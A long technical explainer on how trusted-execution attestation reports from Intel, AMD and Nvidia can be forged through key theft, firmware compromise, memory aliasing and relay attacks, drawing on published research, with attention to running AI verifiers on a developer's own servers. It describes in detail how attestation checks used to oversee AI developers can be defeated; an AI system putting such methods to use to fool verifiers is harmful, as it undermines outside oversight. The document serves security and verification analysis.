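# Forged enclave attestation: key extraction, firmware compromise and what they mean for AI verifiers

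## What an attestation report proves, and four ways to make a false one

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the machine's owner and operating system. Some TEEs hold a single program and are called enclaves; others hold a whole virtual machine and are called confidential VMs. Manufacturers now sell TEEs mainly for the cloud. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs the customers' virtual machines, can read and change anything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, notes that the cloud company can offer only background checks, audits and similar internal policies to guard against abuse of that power. A TEE replaces those policies with encryption and access checks in the chip.

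Isolation alone is of little use to remote users, because they can't see whether the TEE exists. So the hardware also produces an attestation report, a signed statement of the TEE's initial contents and the platform's firmware versions. Intel calls it a quote. The relying party is whoever checks the report and acts on it. Since 2018, researchers have several times stolen the keys that sign these reports or taken over the firmware that writes them. These attacks also matter for a newer use of TEEs, running an AI verifier, which is a program that examines a developer's models or records and gives outsiders a verdict. If the verifier runs in a TEE on the developer's own machines, the attestation report is the outsiders' evidence that the agreed program, not a doctored copy, produced the verdict.

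### One report from start to finish

Suppose that an inspector abroad wants to know that a company's server is running an agreed program. The server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. The company's hypervisor starts the process, although the inspector has no reason to trust it. It hands the initial contents of the virtual machine, page by page, to the secure processor, a separate security core on AMD's chip that manages the memory keys and signs the reports. For each page the secure processor computes a new value from the previous one:

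new value = H(previous value, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

H is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the input changes. The last value in the series is the measurement. Because each step includes the result of the one before, the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different measurement. In a typical launch, according to Asad and colleagues, the measurement covers the virtual machine's own firmware, the Linux kernel with its command line and first file system, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or over the network.

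Once the program is running, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE. It then requests a report from the secure processor and supplies 64 bytes to include in it. These bytes contain a hash that covers both the program's public key and a nonce, a random number the inspector has just sent. The secure processor copies the bytes into the report alongside the measurement and the firmware versions, then signs the report with the attestation key. On AMD's chips, the secure processor computes this key from the firmware versions and the root seed, a secret fused into the chip during manufacture, so the key changes when a firmware version changes.

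The inspector receives a report of about a kilobyte and a public key, and begins by checking the report's signature. AMD's key service supplies a certificate for this particular chip at this firmware version. An intermediate AMD key signed that certificate, and AMD's root key signed the intermediate key, forming a certificate chain. She needs her own copy of the root key, since someone on the network could send her a false one. She also checks AMD's revocation list for certificates that should no longer be trusted. If all these checks pass, she knows that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, but not yet whether its contents are what she wants.

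So she compares the measurement with a value she computed beforehand from the agreed software. This only works if she can rebuild the software byte for byte, and a single timestamp left in a file by the compiler is enough to make the values differ. She also checks that debugging is off and that the nonce is hers, since otherwise the report could be an old one. Finally, she checks that the hash matches the public key she received. Otherwise, messages she encrypts with that key might not go to the program in the TEE.

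The inspector also needs to check the firmware versions. A report is reliable only if certain hardware, firmware and software, together called the trusted computing base (TCB), work properly. The firmware's parts carry a security version number (SVN), which the manufacturer raises when an update fixes a security hole. The inspector sets a minimum SVN and rejects any report below it. If she sets it too low, the company can run old firmware with a known hole and still pass.

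### The same steps at Intel and Nvidia

Intel offers Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for enclaves and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for confidential VMs. In both, software called the quoting enclave signs the report. This SGX enclave, supplied by Intel, runs on the host's processor and generates its own attestation key. Another Intel enclave certifies that key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which the processor derives from a root key in its fuses and from its TCB level. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that Intel keeps a copy of the root key, derives the same PCK and publishes a certificate for it. (Servers with several processors generate shared root keys and register them with Intel.) The chain therefore runs from the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK, and then to Intel.

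TDX depends on an SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, to sign its reports, so an attacker who breaks SGX on a machine can also endanger that machine's TDX reports. Like other enclaves, the quoting enclave stores its data, including the signing key, encrypted in main memory outside the chip. AMD's design keeps the signing key in the secure processor instead. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) therefore treats theft of the attestation key through main memory as a danger for SGX and TDX in particular.

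Nvidia's confidential GPUs, such as the H100, add their own attestation report. They work with a confidential VM on an Intel, AMD or Arm processor, and the VM is supposed to require a signed report on the GPU's firmware before sending the GPU any data. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns a private identity key into each chip and destroys all other copies, whereas Intel keeps its root key. The GPU generates an attestation key at each full reset, and the identity key signs the certificate for it. The relying party compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

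An inspector of an AI workload therefore gets two reports from two manufacturers. Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes the processor and GPU evidence as independent, so something has to check that the two belong together. The confidential VM is the obvious candidate, but if the report about the VM is false, a genuine GPU report is of little use.

### What a genuine report leaves open

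The measurement in an attestation report identifies the software but gives no information about its quality. If the agreed image contains a bug or a back door, the inspector expects that image's hash, and the report can still pass every check.

The measurement is also taken at launch, so it does not change if an intruder exploits a bug an hour later. An intruder who gets in before the program requests its report can have the hardware sign the hash of the intruder's own key. TDX has additional registers in which a virtual machine can record components it loads after launch, but SEV-SNP has no equivalent, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). These registers do not reveal changes made to a program that is already in memory.

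The inspector also can't learn from the report where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues focus their paper on this gap between certifying what is running and showing where it runs. AMD's reports and Intel's certificates contain an identifier for the individual chip, so an inspector can tell one processor from another, but ordinarily nothing connects that identifier to an owner or an address.

### Four routes to a false report

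A false report passes the relying party's checks but misdescribes the machine or software she is dealing with. The simplest way to make one is to steal the attestation key, which signs the reports. Whoever has it can write any measurement into a report, on any computer, without a TEE. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and observes or alters the traffic. The relying party has no defence while the theft is secret. Once it is known, the manufacturer can revoke the key or carry out a TCB recovery, which means patching the vulnerability, raising the SVN, issuing new keys or certificates and rejecting the old versions.

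An attacker can also subvert the firmware that fills in or signs the report, without extracting the key. The signature is then genuine, but the attacker's code determines the contents. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes flaws, found by academic researchers, that might let someone with physical access run arbitrary code on the secure processor. Subverted firmware is less portable than a stolen key because the attacker needs the compromised machine for each new report, unless the firmware also reveals the key.

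An attacker can also make a report false by altering the TEE's memory, without touching the key or the firmware. The hardware measures the program at launch, so the measurement stays the same if the program changes afterward. Johnson and colleagues describe how an attacker can do this through aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in physical memory. The processor protects only one of them, so the attacker can inject code into an enclave by writing through the other. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD acknowledges a related method that attackers with access to the motherboard can use against confidential VMs.

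In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine report from one machine as if it described another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the customer's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's server, which reads the requests and forwards them to the real service so that the answers look right. The hash of the public key is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the customer compares it with the key of the connection she is using. Gu and colleagues therefore propose attesting the temporary key that the server generates for each session.

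That hash does not stop another kind of relay, which Sakurai describes. The attacker launches a TEE on a machine in his own workshop, obtains a genuine report there, and presents it with documents showing that a reputable organisation runs the machine. Every signature is valid, but the relying party fails to notice that the report and the documents come from different computers. *PRA-TLS* (2026) suggests a test for relays in general. Only TEEs on the same machine can derive the same secret key, so a message that can be decrypted only with that key exposes the substitution.

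One route can also lead to another, as when an attacker who can alter memory goes on to steal a key. In the Battering RAM attack, researchers used an interposer to create memory aliases, which gave them read and write access to SGX memory. Intel said in its statement on the attack that this leaves SGX attestation keys, among other things, open to attack.

### Which attackers the manufacturers plan for

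In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats the hypervisor, the motherboard's start-up firmware, the device drivers and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together. It trusts only the chip, the secure processor and the protected virtual machine. An attack that succeeds through software alone is therefore a failure by AMD's own standard. Tom's Hardware reported on one such attack, called Fabricked, in which a malicious host uses the motherboard's start-up firmware to get past SEV-SNP's protection and forge attestation reports.

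SEV-SNP's encryption is meant to stop a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. Physical attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running are out of scope. In 2020, AMD justified this by saying that such attacks are very complex and need a great deal of local access and resources. That justification is weaker now, because Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of recent interposer attacks below $1,000.

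The original SGX, on chips for personal computers, protected memory more strongly than server SGX does. It used a tree of checks to detect altered or outdated contents in protected memory. The checks added memory traffic, and the tree would have had to grow with the much larger memories of servers, so Intel's engineers dropped it from server SGX and relied on encryption alone. Johnson and colleagues compare the two designs and list the same protections against software attacks for both. Against hardware attacks, however, server SGX does not guarantee that memory contents are unaltered or current. It guarantees secrecy only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, not one who watches it change.

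The companies have kept to these limits. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for the interposer attacks on SGX, and repeated that position when researchers extended the method to newer memory (Intel, 2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations. Nvidia's stated goal is broader. Nertney lists interposers on the memory bus among the "basic" physical attacks that the H100 should withstand, and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. But Nertney also leaves encryption of the host's memory to the processor makers, so Nvidia's protection against interposers on the host's memory bus can be no stronger than what Intel and AMD provide.

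The exclusion has exceptions. AMD released updates against the secure-processor flaws in December 2025, even though the attack needs physical access. AMD's current firmware also checks for aliases at start-up and records in the attestation report that it has checked. Intel points owners of newer server chips to an optional integrity mode that adds protection against aliasing.

Asad and colleagues observe that one company usually both runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, and that a cloud customer distrusts this company as the hypervisor's operator but trusts it with physical access to the hardware. That trust is defensible because a large provider caught tampering with its own servers would probably lose far more business than it could gain. Rezabek and colleagues rely on this argument.

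The argument doesn't apply when the host is the party under suspicion. A developer that has agreed to run an AI verifier on its own machines, and has something to hide, owns the servers, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes alone with the hardware. A single server of the right type, kept outside the data centre, may be enough to extract a key, or to produce a genuine report for a TEE whose memory the developer can reach. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but in this case the developer controls that protection.

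## Intel SGX, 2018 to 2022: stolen attestation keys and how trust was restored

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers extracted attestation keys from SGX machines using software alone. Their attacks ran with the powers of a hostile operating system, a threat Intel designed SGX to withstand. Their main target was the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs attestation reports.

The quoting enclave needs its attestation key again after every restart, so it stores the key on the ordinary disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the processor can recompute. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in its fuses, the SVN and the identity of the enclave's developer, in this case Intel. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, 2020) pointed out that the operating system always has this encrypted copy, so anyone who learns the sealing key can decrypt the attestation key at any time.

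### Foreshadow

Modern processors use speculative execution, which means they run instructions that depend on an access check before the check finishes, then discard the results if it fails. The discarded instructions leave traces in the cache, the small fast memory inside the processor, which a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. The Meltdown attack used this method to read an operating system's private memory. It did not work on SGX, because a forbidden read of enclave memory returned a dummy value.

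Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain how they got past the dummy value by making the translation of the memory address fail first. On the affected processors, speculative instructions still received the decrypted data that the first-level cache held for that address. The attack could reach only data in that cache, but the operating system manages enclave memory and can have an enclave's pages moved out and back in, which leaves decrypted copies in the cache without the enclave running any instructions.

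Earlier attacks on SGX had depended on weaknesses in the victim's code, and Intel had told enclave developers that they were responsible for preventing such leaks. Developers could not prevent Foreshadow, which worked even against Intel's own enclaves. Experts had written those enclaves to erase secrets as soon as possible, and nobody had found an obvious flaw in them. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted secrets from the launch enclave, which controls entry into other enclaves, and from the quoting enclave. They used the stolen attestation key to sign counterfeit reports, which Intel's attestation service approved.

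Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its SGX-enabled Core processors, the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its Atom chips. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that a team at KU Leuven notified Intel on 3 January 2018 and that a second team independently did the same on 23 January. There was no fix at that point, so even fully updated machines were vulnerable. The public learned of the flaw on 14 August. The attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs, so if anyone else had used it before then, the victims would probably not have noticed.

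### SGAxe

Intel responded to Foreshadow and related attacks with updates that overwrite the first-level cache and other internal buffers when the processor switches between programs that should not see each other's data. It also launched processors with hardware fixes. Van Schaik and colleagues tested one of these, a Core i9-9900K, with Intel's latest microcode and latest quoting enclave. They had re-enabled a processor feature that operating systems disable by default on such machines, but a hostile operating system can do the same. Intel's attestation service rated the machine TRUSTED, its best status.

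The researchers got around Intel's overwriting of a small buffer by moving data into it afterwards. They pushed the data out of the first-level cache, and a known flaw let them read it as it passed through the buffer on its way to the next cache. They used this method, called CacheOut, on Intel's genuine quoting enclave while the sealing key was in its memory. In five runs they read about 84 per cent of the bytes they wanted correctly. The processor expands the key into a longer series of values for encryption, and they used the redundancy in this series to correct the errors in seconds on a laptop. They then used the sealing key to decrypt the attestation key.

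To show what the key could do, the researchers produced a report with the sentence "This enclave should not be trusted" in place of the measurement hash. Intel's service checked the signature and returned OK. A newer version of the service added a warning that the enclave might need extra protection in its software, but the researchers expected most relying parties to treat the warning as OK, as the messaging app Signal already did. They also used the key on a different computer that had failed attestation because of its graphics hardware, and it then passed as the i9-9900K.

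The researchers had told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June 2020. Until then, even a relying party that accepted only the best attestation status would have accepted the forgeries.

### From a patch to a new status

Intel says SGX has a built-in way to repair security problems found later and to prove to a remote party that a machine has received the repair. Anjuna, which sells SGX software, quotes the Foreshadow researchers as saying that their attack exploits a bug in the implementation and leaves SGX's architecture intact.

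A trusted computing base (TCB) recovery begins with a patch. Intel notes that some parts of the TCB, such as the processor's logic, can't change after manufacture. It therefore often works around a hardware flaw with new microcode, the firmware inside the processor that helps carry out instructions. The new microcode for Foreshadow clears the first-level cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Intel then raises the security version number (SVN).

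The processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off, so the machine has to load them again at every start. On the older SGX machines the motherboard's start-up firmware, the BIOS, must do this before the processor derives its keys. The processor then computes fresh keys from its fuses and the new SVN:

key for version v = D(root key, v)

D is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The processor computes keys for its current version and lower ones, because a patched machine may need to open data it sealed before the patch. It does not compute keys for higher versions.

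Intel must then vouch for the machine's new keys. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016) outlines Intel's original scheme, in which one Intel enclave certifies the processor with its provisioning key. A second enclave uses that certificate to prove its identity to Intel's server and registers an attestation key there. In the later scheme, Intel publishes a certificate for the machine's PCK at the new version.

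Finally, Intel signs and publishes updated TCB information. Fortanix, another SGX software company, describes this as a summary of the existing security updates and the versions Intel considers insecure. The relying party compares the versions used to produce the report with this summary to determine a status. The status names differ slightly between the two schemes.

| Status | Name in the older scheme | Meaning |
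|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | TRUSTED or OK | The machine has the fixes for all flaws that Intel has handled through TCB recovery |
| SWHardeningNeeded | SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | The patches are in place, but the enclave's developer must add protections in software |
| ConfigurationNeeded | CONFIGURATION_NEEDED | The patches are in place, but the machine's settings weaken them |
| OutOfDate | GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The machine lacks the fix for a known vulnerability |

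A machine can stay at ConfigurationNeeded even after its owner tries to fix it. In *TCB Status always quotes ConfigurationNeeded on i5-8400*, a question on Intel's forum, a developer reports that his machine kept that status after he followed Intel's instructions and added a separate graphics card.

Suppose a thief extracted the keys of a machine at version 4, and Intel has since moved to version 5. The stolen key's certificate is for version 4, and changing the number in the report does not change the certificate. To get a certificate for version 5, he needs D(root key, 5). He can't calculate it from D(root key, 4), because he would first have to reverse D to find the root key. Foreshadow and SGAxe obtained keys that the processor had derived, not the root key. The unpatched machine won't produce the version 5 key either. It will if the thief installs the patch, but the patch closes the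 hole he used to steal the old key.

The thief may find a new vulnerability. SGAxe, for example, exploited one in machines already patched against Foreshadow. The stolen key also keeps its old certificate, so a relying party that still accepts version 4 will accept the thief's forgeries along with genuine reports from unpatched machines.

### One group key or one certificate per machine

Intel's original attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), puts many processors in a group with a single public key, and each processor has its own private key. Anyone can check that a member of the group signed a report. In the anonymous mode, nobody can tell which member signed it, or whether two reports came from the same machine. This protects the privacy of PC owners, but it also makes the use of a stolen key harder to detect.

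Van Schaik and colleagues put the size of an EPID group in the millions, and they could have impersonated any number of its members with one stolen key. Their example is Town Crier, a service that supplies website data to programs on a blockchain. It uses several machines to guard against a compromised enclave, but if it goes by majority vote, an attacker with one key can cast every vote. EPID also has a mode that lets a relying party recognise reports signed with the same key, and Intel recommends it by default.

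If Intel gets hold of a stolen EPID key, it can revoke that key alone. If the thief keeps the key secret and signs anonymously, Intel can instead list one of his forged signatures. Every member of the group must then prove, with each new report, that its key did not produce that signature, which the thief can't do. But someone first has to recognise a report as forged, and the signature doesn't show that it is. Intel can also stop trusting the whole group at an outdated version, as it does in a TCB recovery, but honest members then have to patch and get new keys. Revoking single keys makes each attestation slower as the number of revoked keys grows. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues estimated in *SoK*, a 2022 study better known as SGX.Fail, that an attacker with $36 million could compromise about 720,000 machines in one group and publish their keys. A single attestation in that group would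 then take about an hour.

The later scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), gives up this anonymity, but the loss of privacy matters little for servers in a data centre. Every machine has its own PCK and certificate, so a relying party who learns that one machine's key has leaked can reject its certificate without affecting any other machine. Having separate certificates does not help her discover the theft, however. She can also check reports herself against data Intel publishes, instead of sending each one to Intel.

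### How long the patches took

On EPID machines, the new SVN comes with a BIOS update, which the motherboard maker has to prepare and test for each product. For SGX.Fail, van Schaik and colleagues searched every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI for Intel's patches against six SGX vulnerabilities. The median delay between disclosure and patch was 25 days for HP and 125 days for Lenovo. The median across makers was 52 days.

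These figures are optimistic because they include only products that eventually received a patch, and they measure when the patch became available to download, not when owners installed it. Owners usually have to install a BIOS update by hand, and a failed update can damage the motherboard, so the researchers suspect that many machines never get the patch. For comparison, they cite a study of ordinary software that found 78.8 per cent of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

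Microsoft was often faster than the board makers. It released Windows updates for three of the six vulnerabilities within a week, and the slowest took 83 days. But Windows loads microcode after an EPID machine has derived its keys, so the SVN stays the same and the machine still counts as outdated. A relying party who distrusts the operating system should want this, because it could leave the patch out at the next start. Intel has since given DCAP machines a way to raise the SVN while running, without waiting for the board maker.

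Intel's own recovery schedule could also be slow. On 9 August 2022, Intel and outside researchers disclosed several flaws that leak enclave data, including ÆPIC Leak. Two months later, affected machines still had TRUSTED status. Intel had planned to complete the TCB recovery for EPID machines by 7 March 2023, seven months after the disclosure. It moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some of them after van Schaik and colleagues reported what they had done with ÆPIC Leak. The recovery for popular servers and desktops didn't come until January 2023.

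There is a case for some delay, because if Intel changed the status on the day of disclosure, uncompromised machines would fail attestation before their owners could get a patch. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* also says that the process depends on everyone involved deploying the updates, and Intel doesn't control the board makers. But the delay left machines with the best status open to a publicly known attack for months.

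### Secret Network and PowerDVD

Secret Network is a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions and its programs' data private. In October 2022 its currency had a total market value of about $150 million. All its enclaves shared one 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which they derived the keys to everything on the network. The seed had not changed since the network started. A new machine received a copy if it passed attestation, and its owner did not need the deposit of about $35,100 that the network required from those who propose new blocks.

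Many in the network's community thought ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the published attack had not covered the kind of server the documentation required. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a Xeon E-2334 processor, found that the attack worked on it, and joined the network. Intel's service still rated the machine as trusted. They extracted the sealing key from the network's enclave and used it to decrypt the seed. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which they believe would let an attacker run a whole node outside SGX.

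With the seed, an attacker could read every private balance and transfer on the network, past and future, but could not steal funds, because the blockchain does not rely on SGX to prevent theft. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions. Secret Network then stopped accepting machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, but its design made the seed hard to replace, and a new seed would not protect old transactions. A TCB recovery can restore trust in a machine's future reports, but it can't make a leaked secret confidential again.

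CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It uses SGX to keep the decryption keys from the PC's owner, who might want to copy the discs. The weakness here was that CyberLink accepted machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, so the researchers didn't need a new attack. They ran Foreshadow, by then four years old, on an unpatched Skylake processor and extracted its attestation key. A short script then took the place of Intel's quoting enclave and signed whatever they wanted. They then extracted the disc keys, which let them play films on any hardware and copy the discs.

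CyberLink ignored a warning from Intel's service, while Secret Network never received one. The researchers expected CyberLink to continue as before because it could hardly require all film viewers to update their BIOS.

### Which machines to accept

Intel reports the status to the relying party and leaves her to decide whether to accept the machine. If she accepts only fully updated machines, she will turn away many honest owners. Researchers have found several SGX flaws in some years, and owners typically wait 52 days for each patch, so a consumer service could lose a large share of its users for months at a time. Owners whose board maker never issues the patch would stay locked out. If she accepts outdated machines, anyone with an old computer and a published attack may be able to forge reports.

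Some relying parties allow a grace period, accepting outdated machines for, say, 30 days after Intel publishes new TCB information. During that period a thief can use a known attack. Van Schaik and colleagues also advise developers to limit the damage from any one leak, for example by using many separate keys instead of one master key, or by admitting machines only by invitation.

An inspector who deals with a few servers belonging to one company has an easier choice than CyberLink. She can refuse all outdated machines until the company patches them, and no members of the public lose a service in the meantime. But in the months between the disclosure of a flaw and Intel's TCB recovery, a vulnerable server can still have the best status, so this policy would not exclude it. If she knows about the flaw, she can refuse all processors of the affected models until Intel completes the recovery.

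## AMD's first servers, 2019: a signing key that could not be replaced

A patched SGX machine can regain trust because the patch gives it new keys. AMD's first EPYC server processors, code-named Naples, could not get new keys this way. Their Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the predecessor of SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never sees. Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) that whoever controls a Naples server can extract the key that SEV's attestation depends on, and that AMD could not fix this with a firmware update.

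### Attestation in the original SEV

That key is the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The secure processor derives it from a secret in the chip's fuses, and AMD issues a certificate for it. The CEK signs an intermediate key, which signs the key that the customer and the secure processor use to agree on a shared secret. The hypervisor carries their messages but can't compute the shared secret from them.

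The customer then sends the virtual machine's initial contents unencrypted, so they must not include anything confidential. The secure processor hashes them and returns the hash over the protected channel, along with the SEV interface version its firmware supports. If the hash is right, the customer sends the key for an encrypted disk, and the virtual machine can start the confidential work. Anyone who has a CEK can impersonate the secure processor in this exchange.

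### Running modified firmware on the secure processor

The secure processor first runs a small program in permanent memory, which AMD can't change after manufacture. This program loads the secure processor's operating system from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. The operating system then loads the SEV firmware and is supposed to check the firmware's signature too. Buhren and colleagues found a flaw in the operating system's check, which let them load SEV firmware they had modified.

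An attacker must write the modified firmware to the flash chip, either with physical access or, on some motherboards, remotely through the ordinary update mechanism. The researchers' version could read and write the secure processor's memory, and they used it to extract the CEKs of three EPYC processors. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with an extracted key and published the signature, which anyone can check against AMD's certificate.

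CTS Labs, an Israeli security company, had reported similar flaws in 2018, but its researchers did not discuss the consequences for SEV when they presented the details.

### Why the patch did not help

AMD confirmed the flaws and released corrected firmware. But the permanent program accepts any version that AMD has signed, including the vulnerable ones. The owner of a patched server could therefore reinstall an old version, extract the CEK and then restore the patch.

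AMD told the researchers that it could block the old versions with a fuse setting that makes the chip accept only firmware signed with a different key. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. The setting would not have been enough, because a CEK stolen before the change would still work. The CEK depends only on the secret in the fuses, so it stays the same for the life of the chip. Customers also couldn't verify that a server was running firmware signed with the new key.

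SEV let customers demand a minimum interface version, but the firmware itself enforced this minimum, so an attacker who had replaced the firmware could make it return any version number. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the version was only a field in the report. Every firmware version used the same signing key, so customers couldn't detect a false number from the signature.

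Buhren and colleagues gave AMD the extracted keys so it could revoke their certificates. Revocation works only for thefts AMD knows about, and a chip whose CEK is revoked can't get a new one, because its fuses produce only one. A later paper by two of the three researchers and others, *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021), calls the CEK impossible to revoke. An inspector relying on SEV would have had to refuse all Naples servers, since she couldn't tell a sound one from a compromised one.

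### What a stolen key allowed

A cloud company could use a stolen CEK to fake SEV. It would create its own key for agreeing on the shared secret and certify that key with the CEK, so the customer's checks would pass. The company would then know the shared secret, so it could return the hash the customer expected and receive the disk key. The virtual machine would run unencrypted, perhaps on a server without SEV.

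The company could read the customer's data this way, but Buhren and colleagues also suggest a financial motive. Many hypervisors save memory by storing identical pages from different virtual machines only once. That is impossible when each virtual machine has its own encryption key, so SEV makes hosting more expensive. A dishonest company could charge extra for SEV without turning it on, and fit more customers onto each server.

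A stolen CEK also endangers virtual machines already running on genuine, fully patched servers. Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers to balance load or cope with failures. Under SEV, the secure processor on the original server checks the destination's certificate chain, then encrypts the virtual machine's memory and sends the decryption keys in a form that only the destination can open. A rogue administrator could start a migration and present a destination key that he had certified with a stolen CEK. The secure processor would accept this key, and he could decrypt the exported memory.

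The CEK for this attack can come from any SEV processor, including one outside the victim's data centre. Customers can forbid migration, but the researchers thought most would allow it because cloud companies need it to keep services running. They proposed the fake-SEV and migration attacks but did not report carrying out either in full.

The researchers tried an attack that needs modified firmware on the victim's server but no stolen key. SEV has a debugging function that decrypts a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor, but only if the customer has allowed it. The researchers installed firmware that ignored the customer's choice and read encrypted memory in plain text.

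### A different key for each version

Buhren and colleagues expected AMD's firmware to have bugs, so they proposed that the secure processor derive the signing key from both the chip's secret and the firmware versions. Each update would then replace the key. AMD adopted a similar idea in SEV-SNP, which it introduced with the third generation of EPYC, code-named Milan. These processors sign attestation reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).

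The 2021 paper by Buhren and colleagues reconstructs the derivation from AMD's firmware. It begins with a 48-byte starting secret, the root seed, which the chip derives from its fuses. For each layer of firmware, the chip hashes the secret a number of times that depends on the layer's SVN:

number of hashes = 255 − SVN

If a layer is at SVN 10, the chip hashes the starting secret 245 times. At SVN 8, it does so 247 times. Newer firmware therefore needs fewer hashes, and it can get from the SVN 10 secret to the SVN 8 secret by hashing twice more. As with Intel's keys, there is no way back up from 8 to 10. Suppose a thief has broken the firmware at SVN 8 and taken that version's secret:

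| SVN | Hashes from the starting secret | Can the thief compute this secret? |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 245 | No |
| 9 | 246 | No |
| 8 | 247 | He already has it |
| 7 | 248 | Yes, with one more hash |
| 0 | 255 | Yes, with eight more hashes |

Shen and Qin list the updatable layers on Milan as the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. When the chip finishes one layer, it puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes it again to get the starting value for the next layer. Without the zeros, hashing the SVN 10 secret again would give the SVN 9 secret, and the two layers' chains would overlap. After the last layer, the secure processor derives the VCEK from the result.

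The program in permanent memory does the hashing for the first layer before any updatable firmware runs. It then gives the firmware the starting value for the next layer and the secret for the version just below the current one, which the firmware can use to compute older keys. An attacker who breaks the firmware should therefore be unable to recover the starting secret. Anyone who obtains that secret can compute the key for every version, past or future. Researchers have since extracted it from Milan chips, with a physical attack in 2021 and with software alone in 2026.

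Asad and colleagues point out that someone who steals only a VCEK can't use it to work out the VCEK for any other version, older or newer, because the step from the secret to the key is also one-way.

Even with a versioned key, a server's owner can still reinstall old firmware, and Shen and Qin assume that an attacker can do so at any time. But the old firmware can't produce the new version's key, so the relying party can detect the downgrade. Milan and its successors also still have a CEK for virtual machines that use the older forms of SEV, so the relying party should insist on a report from SEV-SNP.

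### Getting the certificate from AMD

Every VCEK needs its own certificate, which AMD supplies through a public web service called the Key Distribution System. The relying party's software sends the service the chip's identifier and firmware versions from the report. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the service generates each certificate on request and does not store it. AMD must therefore be able to recompute the keys of the chips it has sold. Each certificate is valid for seven years and contains the chip's identifier and the SVN of each firmware component.

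Suppose the inspector accepts nothing below SVN 10, and the company she is inspecting has stolen the SVN 8 secret from its own server. If the company forges a report that lists version 8, the signature is valid but she rejects the report as too old. If the forged report lists version 10, she fetches the version 10 certificate, which contains a different public key, so the signature fails. On Naples, the second forgery would have worked because one certificate covered every version.

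### Setting the minimum version

An SEV-SNP report contains more than one set of version numbers, and the inspector has to apply her minimum to the right one. The current version is that of the running firmware. The reported version is the one from which the secure processor derived the signing key, and it can be lower. Asad and colleagues explain that after an update, AMD's service may need time to make the new certificates available, and until then the server can keep signing with the older key. The host chooses the reported version, but the firmware rejects any value above the current one.

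The verifier's minimum must apply to the reported version, because that version determines which certificate she fetches. A thief with a key for SVN 8 can write 10 in the current-version field and the signature will still be valid, as it was on Naples. But if he writes 10 as the reported version, she will fetch the certificate for 10, and his signature will fail against it.

AMD has tried to shorten the period in which servers sign with old keys. According to its specification, customers can fetch certificates for versions AMD has not yet released, so the certificates are ready when the update arrives. But the specification also lists an error for requests above the latest version.

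After an update, the host can also commit to the new firmware. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, from the Linux kernel project, says this prevents a return to earlier versions and raises the reported version to match. But the host has to give the command, so a company that wants to keep its old firmware available can choose not to.

The inspector also needs a separate minimum SVN for each firmware component. A thief who has the secrets from an old bootloader can choose any SVN for the layers above it, because he can do their hashing himself. For example, he could produce a valid key for a bootloader at SVN 8 with microcode at SVN 255. The 2021 paper does not count this as a vulnerability, since the low bootloader number already marks the machine as insecure. But the inspector could miss that number if she checked only the microcode or compared all the versions as one long number.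 AMD's newer processors also add a component and arrange the numbers differently, so her software has to read them according to the processor family.

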